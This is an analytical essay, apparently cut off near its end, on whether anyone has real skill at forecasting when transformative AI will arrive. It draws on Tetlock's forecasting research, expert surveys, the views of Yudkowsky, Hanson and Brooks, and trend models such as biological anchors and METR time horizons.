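# Does anyone have real expertise in forecasting when transformative AI will arrive?

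## What forecasting skill is and how it can be tested

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as farming or industrial machinery did. Machine-learning researchers, professional forecasters, economists, heads of AI laboratories and users of online prediction platforms all publish estimates of when it will arrive, and their dates differ by decades. People act on these estimates. For example, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and said this estimate was important to how highly the organisation planned to rank AI risk. Yet Karnofsky (2016) also wrote, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the question has many of the features of developments that are "nearly impossible to forecast".

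People may want dates even if nobody can supply good ones. During the Second World War, the young statistician Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". To judge whether dates for transformative AI are any better, we need to know whether some of the people who give them have a skill that others lack, and how anyone could tell.

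### Transformative AI, AGI and dates that do not compare

Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
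- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human labour.
- It can itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

Neither version is precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the published definitions, argues that it is far from obvious what change on the scale of the industrial revolution would mean. Open Philanthropy later conceded that most people who come across its definition misunderstand it.

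Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, so it is defined by its abilities rather than its effects. Its definition also varies. The one used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's refers to virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start of 2026 people were arguing over whether AGI already existed. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, said it did not and proposed a milestone that would be harder to weaken, a population of AI systems that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thought this possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and guessed that many who say AGI is already here would find that view crazy.

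Forecasts for what sounds like the same event can differ because they define it differently. Around mid-2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first "general" AI in November 2030, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036 for the latter. According to Longterm Wiki, the stricter question requires one system to pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's), show robotic abilities and score highly on tests of knowledge and coding. A system could transform science but fail to meet these criteria because it has no robotic skill, or meet them and leave the economy largely unchanged for years. Two people who predict "AGI by 2030" and "transformative AI by 2045" may therefore have the same expectations about how AI will develop.

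Even a carefully defined forecasting question needs a rule for how it will be settled, or "resolved". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland answers the institute's question about the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. He looked up the rules of the institute that awards the prize and found that two years must pass after publication, so a correct proof published late in 2026 would not count until late in 2028. He put the chance at 2%, almost entirely because of that rule.

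### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose the wording is settled. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, those to which they give 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average over many questions is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters on the same three questions:

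| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 3 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.277 | | 0.113 |

A came closer to the truth on two of the three questions, but because of one confident miss, A still did worse than a person who answers 50% to everything, who always scores 0.25. Three questions are also far too few to rank anyone. If the third event had happened, A would have averaged 0.01 and B 0.18.

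A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. For this reason the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose experiments are the main evidence on forecasting skill, also measures how well people distinguish events that happen from those that do not. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) prefer a logarithmic score for catastrophes and other extreme events. If such an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, only a little worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%. On the logarithmic scale, the penalty for the 1% forecast is twice as large, 4.6 against 2.3.

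### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

Starting in the late 1980s, Tetlock collected forecasts from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Jason Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, participants rated three possible outcomes for each question from 0 to 10. For example, a country's economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the total at about 28,000 predictions, while *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio item, puts it at more than 82,000. The larger number probably counts each of the three ratings separately.

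The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Experts also struggled to beat specialists from other fields who were answering outside their own subject. Formal statistical models beat everyone. These results have been retold as the claim that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which Tetlock and colleagues reject. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that the test was unfairly hard on experts.

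The averages hid a difference in accuracy between two kinds of expert, which qualifications, political ideology and access to secret information did not explain. Tetlock called them "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, apply it everywhere and are quick to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources, think in probabilities and change direction in mid-argument, so they tend to say "however" when a hedgehog would say "moreover". Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule too, though not by much, while hedgehogs did worse than both. This is a reason to be wary of choosing AI forecasters by how sure they sound or how elegant their theory is.

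Tetlock's second programme, the Good Judgment Project, had much more encouraging results. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions. Most of the questions were about geopolitics, and most were due to resolve in one month to a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for the project. Each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams with each other. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) collects the results. The project's leaders report that it beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information by 25 to 30%. (The percentages seem to be reductions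 in Brier score.) The researchers also randomly assigned some forecasters a training module of about an hour, which improved accuracy in all four years.

About 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, kept their status from one year to the next. If they had only been lucky, nearly all of them would have lost it. Forecasting skill therefore exists and lasts, and it can be identified from people's past scores but not from their credentials.

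### How far ahead the skill reaches

None of this covers the time horizons over which people forecast transformative AI. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. At five years, he said, hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance, and those who do still fail to beat simple extrapolation. In *Superforecasting*, published the same year, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

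That statement is stronger than the data supported. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* re-examines the 2005 scores and finds that accuracy declined less over longer horizons than the usual summary suggests. Tetlock has since changed his position too, writing with colleagues that the 2005 study had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond three to five years is futile. They have also scored a small batch of its forecasts that came due only in 2022.

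In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change over the same periods. On nuclear weapons, specialists were clearly more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for non-specialists. They also beat a rule that predicted the true frequency of such events, which no one could have known in advance. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092).

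This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but it is limited. The first round had 13 forecasters and the second had 34, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say they made success more likely by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Unlike AI forecasters, the nuclear specialists also had a list of some twenty candidates to compare with one another. Some had a weapons programme under way or abandoned, while others were merely thought capable of building a bomb.

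### When experience produces reliable judgement

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer a general explanation of why expertise helps with some forecasts, such as those about bombs, and not with others, such as those about borders. Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes among fire commanders and nurses, had expected to disagree. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which reliable cues precede the outcome, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns has both, because infections show early signs and the nurse learns within a day or two whether a hunch was right. A stock-picker gets plenty of feedback but has no reliable cues, because the price already reflects what the public knows. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political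 forecasting in the same class as stock-picking. They point out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

The arrival of transformative AI offers forecasters little regularity to learn from. Karnofsky counts two comparable transitions in about 10,000 years, too few for anyone to learn the warning signs. Some inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, have grown at fairly steady rates, but this alone doesn't show that forecasters can use them to predict the date of a social upheaval.

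Forecasting transformative AI does worse on feedback. The event happens once, at an unknown distance, and a forecaster who said "2040" in 2020 has learned almost nothing since about whether that was right. The little feedback available can also mislead. Years without a transformation seem to support sceptics, and benchmark records seem to support enthusiasts, but we would expect to see both whether the event was five years away or thirty. Forecasters can't rely on confidence instead, since Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot tell their sound intuitions from their unsound ones by how sure they feel.

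AI researchers get fast, clear feedback on some questions, such as whether a training method works. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for cases where people have real skill at one task but none at a closely related one, and don't notice where their skill ends. Their example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. A machine-learning researcher who is asked when AGI will arrive may be in the same position.

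A forecaster can also build an explicit model instead of relying on intuition. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that formal rules outperform human judgement where the regularities are weak. But such rules require, among other things, a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and little risk that changing conditions will make the rule obsolete. Transformative AI has no body of similar cases, and changing conditions are part of what the forecaster is trying to predict.

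### Three tests

Nobody can score forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive before it does, so the evidence about any group of forecasters has to come from questions that have already resolved. We can ask three questions about that evidence.

**Is the forecaster calibrated?** Testing this takes dozens of resolved questions with stated probabilities, preferably about AI, such as those that superforecasters and specialists answered in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most older AI predictions can't be tested this way because they lacked probabilities or were too vague to resolve.

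**Does the forecaster beat simple trend extrapolation?** Anyone can score well on easy questions, so accuracy means little without a simple baseline for comparison. Self-driving taxis made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. As a baseline, Mayland doubled that share every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert on the same panel forecast 7.3% for 2027. To show that their knowledge of AI improves their forecasts, the experts need smaller errors than this extrapolation.

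**Does accuracy on near questions carry over to the date of arrival?** Kokotajlo thinks that good forecasting habits are general, because people who did well on some kinds of geopolitical question tended to do well on others, but he accepts that the tournament provides no direct evidence about advanced AI. The 25-year study offers some support. On nuclear proliferation, where specialists were more accurate, errors grew less than half as fast as they did on borders as forecasts reached further ahead. But Tetlock had also asked in 1997 about nuclear war, which, like transformative AI, had no series of past cases to learn from. The proliferation specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others 18%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%.

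## The case that no one can forecast the arrival

People who doubt that anyone can forecast the arrival of transformative AI draw different conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that nobody can know the date and that transformative AI may therefore be close. The economist Robin Hanson and the roboticist Rodney Brooks think it is a long way off. Their position needs more support than Yudkowsky's because it is itself a forecast, and they have to explain how they can see forty years ahead if machine-learning researchers can't.

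### Sixty years of "in twenty years"

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, a study of 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put the arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and that predictions that had already failed looked much like recent ones.

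If people predict "about twenty years" in 1960, in 1980 and again in 2000, the date seems to depend on when they made the prediction and not on anything they know about AI. Twenty years is also convenient for forecasters, because it is soon enough to interest a funder but so far off that few people will check the prediction.

More charitably, someone who has said "twenty years" for decades may be consistent. Suppose they have no idea which year is likelier than another, and think AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already. However long they have waited, they will give it a 50% chance of arriving within the next twenty years. But they aren't telling us anything about how close AI has come.

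The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, pointed out that the public dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person justified the prediction, and they acknowledged the error. Even after the correction, BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a news item about one of Grace's surveys, repeated that a 2012 study found experts no more accurate than the public, which is probably a reference to this comparison.

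AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation and found that people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than people outside the field. It suspected that optimists are more likely to choose the subject and to make public statements about it, and guessed that these effects shift the typical date by a couple of decades at most. This conclusion is milder than Armstrong and Sotala's, and it leaves open whether the experts knew more or were only more optimistic.

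### What researchers answer depends on the question

Public predictions come from people who wanted to make them. A survey can also reach researchers who haven't made public predictions, and AI Impacts has run four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before, found email addresses for 92% of them and offered $50 for taking part. The team received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

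The 85% who did not reply might think differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that a low response rate is normal for a mailing of this size. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to reply, and those who did reply expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than the other respondents. On that evidence, a fully representative sample would give a slightly earlier date. This defence is mostly convincing, but there are problems with the answers themselves.

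AI Impacts asked about full human-level performance in two ways and assigned the wording at random. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups read the instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. The combined results come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the typical individual answers from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*:

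| 2023 survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Median number of years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Even-odds year, all answers combined | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The occupations date should therefore come no later than the tasks date, but the researchers put it 69 years later. They were assigned a wording at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs on average, yet the change of wording was enough to move the estimate from 30% to 2%.

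Someone who knows when an event will happen should give roughly the same date however the event is described. An astronomer will give the same date whether asked when the Moon will next cover the Sun or when the next total solar eclipse is due. The AI researchers gave different dates for the two descriptions, so it is hard to say which date they believe, and a belief that changes with the wording can be accurate only by luck.

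Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022, but they suggest several explanations. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and pictured employers replacing their staff. Any of these could explain part of the gap. But if questions about four jobs can move an estimate by decades, the researchers hadn't thought the question through before they answered it, which makes their estimates unreliable even if they are consistent.

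Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and the other half gave a probability for a fixed year. On the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

The headline date depends on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski merged the tasks and occupations answers, took medians instead of means, and got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. Even then, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski also found that people report the tasks date far more often than the occupations date. AI Impacts itself reported only the tasks date in its announcement, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and admitted there that this was a biased choice.

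Grace writes in the FAQ that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and she defends the surveys on two other grounds. First, they disproved a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. Second, governments act on some view of the future whenever they regulate a technology or leave it alone, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are better than the unstated guess of whichever official is in charge. Both are fair reasons to run the survey, but they don't give us reason to believe the 2047 forecast.

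### Thirty years that took under two

The surveys also cover narrower abilities, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2023 the researchers gave even odds that AI would prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and even odds that it would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the headline finding as "sooner than we thought". Mathematics was apparently an exception. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), reports a median date of about 2054 for solving a major open problem, a few years later than the 2023 median.

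In the same month that the survey came out, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI released 372 papers of new mathematical results, which the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

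An even-odds date of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier years, so an early solution doesn't refute the forecast. But if a researcher had assumed the same chance of a solution in each year, the chance of one within the 21 months it actually took would have been about 4%. A field that makes hundreds of forecasts will see some events that unlikely. The miss on publishable theorems is harder to excuse, because the same people's forecast for that question was also too late, by about two decades. The two questions are closely related, so the misses count for less than two independent failures, but both concern what AI researchers' own systems will soon be able to do, which the researchers should know about.

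The surveyed researchers expected AI's progress in mathematics to come much later than it did. That error weakens the case of those who think AI is far off as much as it weakens the experts' credibility. Anyone who cites the surveys for a distant date now has to explain why the same researchers would be about right, or too early, about everything else.

### Yudkowsky: insiders don't see it coming

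Yudkowsky argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) that major inventions often look decades away to the people closest to them, even a few years before they arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

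The title refers to an experiment in which psychologists let smoke seep into a room. Most people who were alone reported it, but most who sat with calm companions did not. A fire alarm helps by making it socially acceptable to leave, even for people who have already smelled the smoke. Yudkowsky claims that no event will do this for AGI. He argues that researchers will not agree it is near until it is very near or already here, so we can infer little from the absence of agreement.

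At a conference, Yudkowsky questioned a panel of prominent researchers who were confident that AGI was decades away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very sure AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. This is a good test because someone who can forecast AI progress thirty years ahead should find it easy to forecast the next two.

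Mathematicians reacted similarly to the October release. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their responses, including Tim Santens's comment that he had thought a result related to the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction". Outsiders generally did no better. Todd recounts that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

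The argument's weakness is that Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived sooner than an insider expected. AI's history has plenty of cases where insiders expected progress too soon, such as Herbert Simon's claim in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon was as much an insider as Fermi. Together, the cases show that insiders' dates are unreliable in both directions, which supports "we don't know" but not "it may well be soon". Yudkowsky mostly accepts this. He wrote that the essay did not argue that AGI was near, only that nobody was entitled to be confident that it was far.

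Yudkowsky thinks people can know *that* something will happen without knowing *when*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares compare this to knowing that an ice cube in hot water will melt without being able to predict where each molecule will go. He has used the same distinction to argue against calculating a date for AGI from the computing power of the brain. The distinction is sound, but it makes his own position difficult to test, because a prediction without a date can't be proven wrong.

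In one exchange, in late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects smoother, more predictable progress, did give numerical forecasts. They looked for a question on which they disagreed and chose whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano 8%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the prediction of a medal by 2025 as correct.

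Yudkowsky did better because he gave twice the probability to what happened. His Brier score is 0.71 at worst and Christiano's is 0.85, so both did much worse than if they had answered 50%. One question isn't enough to judge whose picture of AI is better. But both had thought about AI progress for years and disagreed about nearly everything else, and both considered the medal unlikely less than four years before it came.

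### Hanson: ask people only about what they have seen

Hanson tried to get round the problem with surveys. He asked people with at least twenty years' experience how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, instead of asking them to predict the future of the whole field. The typical answer was 5 to 10%, and hardly anyone had noticed progress speeding up. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

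Hanson's question is a good one because it is limited to the part of the subject where, on Kahneman and Klein's account, researchers may have real skill. But he asked only a dozen or so people, mostly in casual conversation, and nobody has a scale for measuring "5% of the way to human level". Someone who gives that figure after twenty years of work on machine vision may just mean that a lot remains to be done.

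The estimate depends even more on the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose the first twenty years cover 5% of the distance and the pace then doubles every twenty years. The next periods cover 10%, 20% and 40%, and the whole journey takes about 86 years instead of 400. Starting from 10%, it takes about 68. Hanson's respondents saw no such acceleration, but he began asking them in 2012, the year deep learning took off. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, most researchers said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. Their median experience was only five years, much less than that of Hanson's veterans, but there were far more of them and they had seen the years that matter most. Mathematics in 2026 is a clear example of a subfield that did not progress at a constant pace.

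Hanson still expects a long wait, for reasons that don't depend on the dozen conversations. In 2020 he and Keller Scholl examined how open 832 types of American job were to automation between 1999 and 2019. They found that the same features made a job easy to automate at the start and end of the period, and they saw no sign of a revolution. He has since argued that falling birth rates will shrink the population and slow innovation, which could delay human-level AI by a very long time if it hasn't arrived by then. The jobs study is evidence about the years it covers, but those years end before ChatGPT was released.

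### Brooks: the demonstration is not the product

Brooks built robots at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Few sceptics have taken such a risk of being publicly proved wrong. Most of his predictions were that something would not happen before a given year. For example, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

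Brooks argues that people confuse a demonstration with a product. A car that drives itself in a video still needs years of work on rare situations, followed by regulation, manufacturing and the slow replacement of the cars people already own. He has been largely right about this. In 2018, when several car companies were promising driverless cars for everyone within two or three years, he predicted that even a taxi service limited to fixed stops and good weather would not come before 2022. He was also right that electric cars would make up less than 30% of American sales until at least 2027, and that nobody would be buying flying cars.

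Company leaders have a poor record on the same kind of question. Of the five prominent forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one about the olympiad medal came true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the worst, so one in five probably understates how often such people are right.

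Brooks's own score slightly overstates his skill, for a different reason. A prediction of "no earlier than 2048" can be wrong only if the event happens before then, so a forecaster who makes every date late enough will look good for decades. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check his calibration.

Brooks has also underestimated the pace of progress in an area where he should have been least likely to be wrong. He said that a driverless taxi service that picked passengers up and dropped them off wherever they chose, even within a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo was selling something very close to that in San Francisco by 2025. Brooks replies that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, and that the cars don't always stop exactly where the passenger wants. Those are real limitations, but his prediction holds only if it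 is read strictly.

In his latest scorecard, dated 1 January 2026, Brooks added forecasts for the next ten years and said that robots' dexterity would still be poor compared with that of human hands after 2036. The mathematical results of the following autumn don't contradict any of his dated predictions, since none were about proofs. But they do count against using his record as a general reason to expect slow progress. Proofs don't have to be manufactured, approved by regulators or sold, so they avoid the delays that Brooks knows well. Those delays do apply to much of what would make AI transformative. Even there, his record covers cars and robots, and he has made no dated forecast of how much of the economy AI could change without either.

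## The case that models and knowledge of AI make useful forecasts

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys had little time to work out a date. Other people build explicit models, extend measured trends or work in the labs that train the newest systems, and they think this lets them forecast better. Several have published enough forecasts with specific dates for us to check.

### Biological anchors

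In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky argued that there is no robust expert consensus on when transformative AI will arrive because no established field studies the question. He still thought a quantitative model could narrow the range of likely dates.

The model he relied on most was a 169-page draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. People call it "biological anchors" because it uses brains and evolution as guides to how much computing AI will need. It has four steps:

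1. Estimate the computation needed to train a transformative system. Cotra did this in six ways. One of the lowest estimates starts from a brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is a guess at all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much training a brain-sized neural network would need.
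2. Estimate how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast better algorithms reduce the amount needed.
3. Estimate how much the richest developer will spend on training one system, and how fast that budget will grow.
4. Find the year in which the developer can afford the computation. Doing this for the whole range of estimates gives a probability for each year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

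This simplified version uses invented numbers. In 2025 a developer has $1 billion and each dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, so the developer can afford 10²⁷. Every 2.5 years, the price of computing halves, the budget doubles, and better algorithms halve the computation needed. The last column shows the results if algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months instead.

| Computation needed with 2025 algorithms | Affordable in | Affordable with faster algorithms |
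|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2033 | 2029 |
| 10³³ | 2042 | 2034 |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2038 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs moves the forecast date by only about eight years, so the model can be useful even though nobody knows the true amount. But an error in one growth rate can move the date by as much or more.

Yudkowsky objects that the first step is uninformative because brains and computers use computation so differently that a figure for one does not constrain the other. He adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict when AGI will arrive. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the computation AI needs depends on which algorithms people discover, which nobody can know in advance.

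In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses critics have found but says the model is still useful for setting limits. If developers will be able to afford the computing power in even some of its most extreme estimates this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI won't arrive by 2100. That is a good reply to someone who is sure AI is centuries away, but it doesn't support 2052 as a best guess or help anyone choose between 2030 and 2060.

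In 2022, Cotra moved her own even-odds date to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* quotes her explanation that the change came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events. The piece calls it a little suspicious that her forecast moved in the same direction as the general mood, though she made the change before ChatGPT came out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was right about the AI boom and the gains from training larger models, and most of her critics were wrong, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. One reason, shown in the table's last column, is that algorithms for language models have improved several times faster than she assumed. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

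### What measured trends can predict

Forecasts for the next year are easier to check. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI systems, extends trends in several measures of ability. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), it fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and tested how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. On three of the four measures, progress had sped up. Two straight lines fitted best, one for earlier models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The line for reasoning models was about two to three times as steep.

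Several other curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress would be. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

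In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
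| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

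The benchmark forecasts are impressive, even though OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% before many people answered. The revenue forecast missed because many respondents expected revenue to keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. Their median answers were 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for biological and similar weapons and 65% for autonomous behaviour, and OpenAI raised all three. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to judge by.

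People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what the scores mean for the wider economy. We therefore can't use a good record of forecasting benchmarks to judge which of them has the better arrival date.

### When the doubling time changes

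METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the trend in time horizons that many forecasters extend. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

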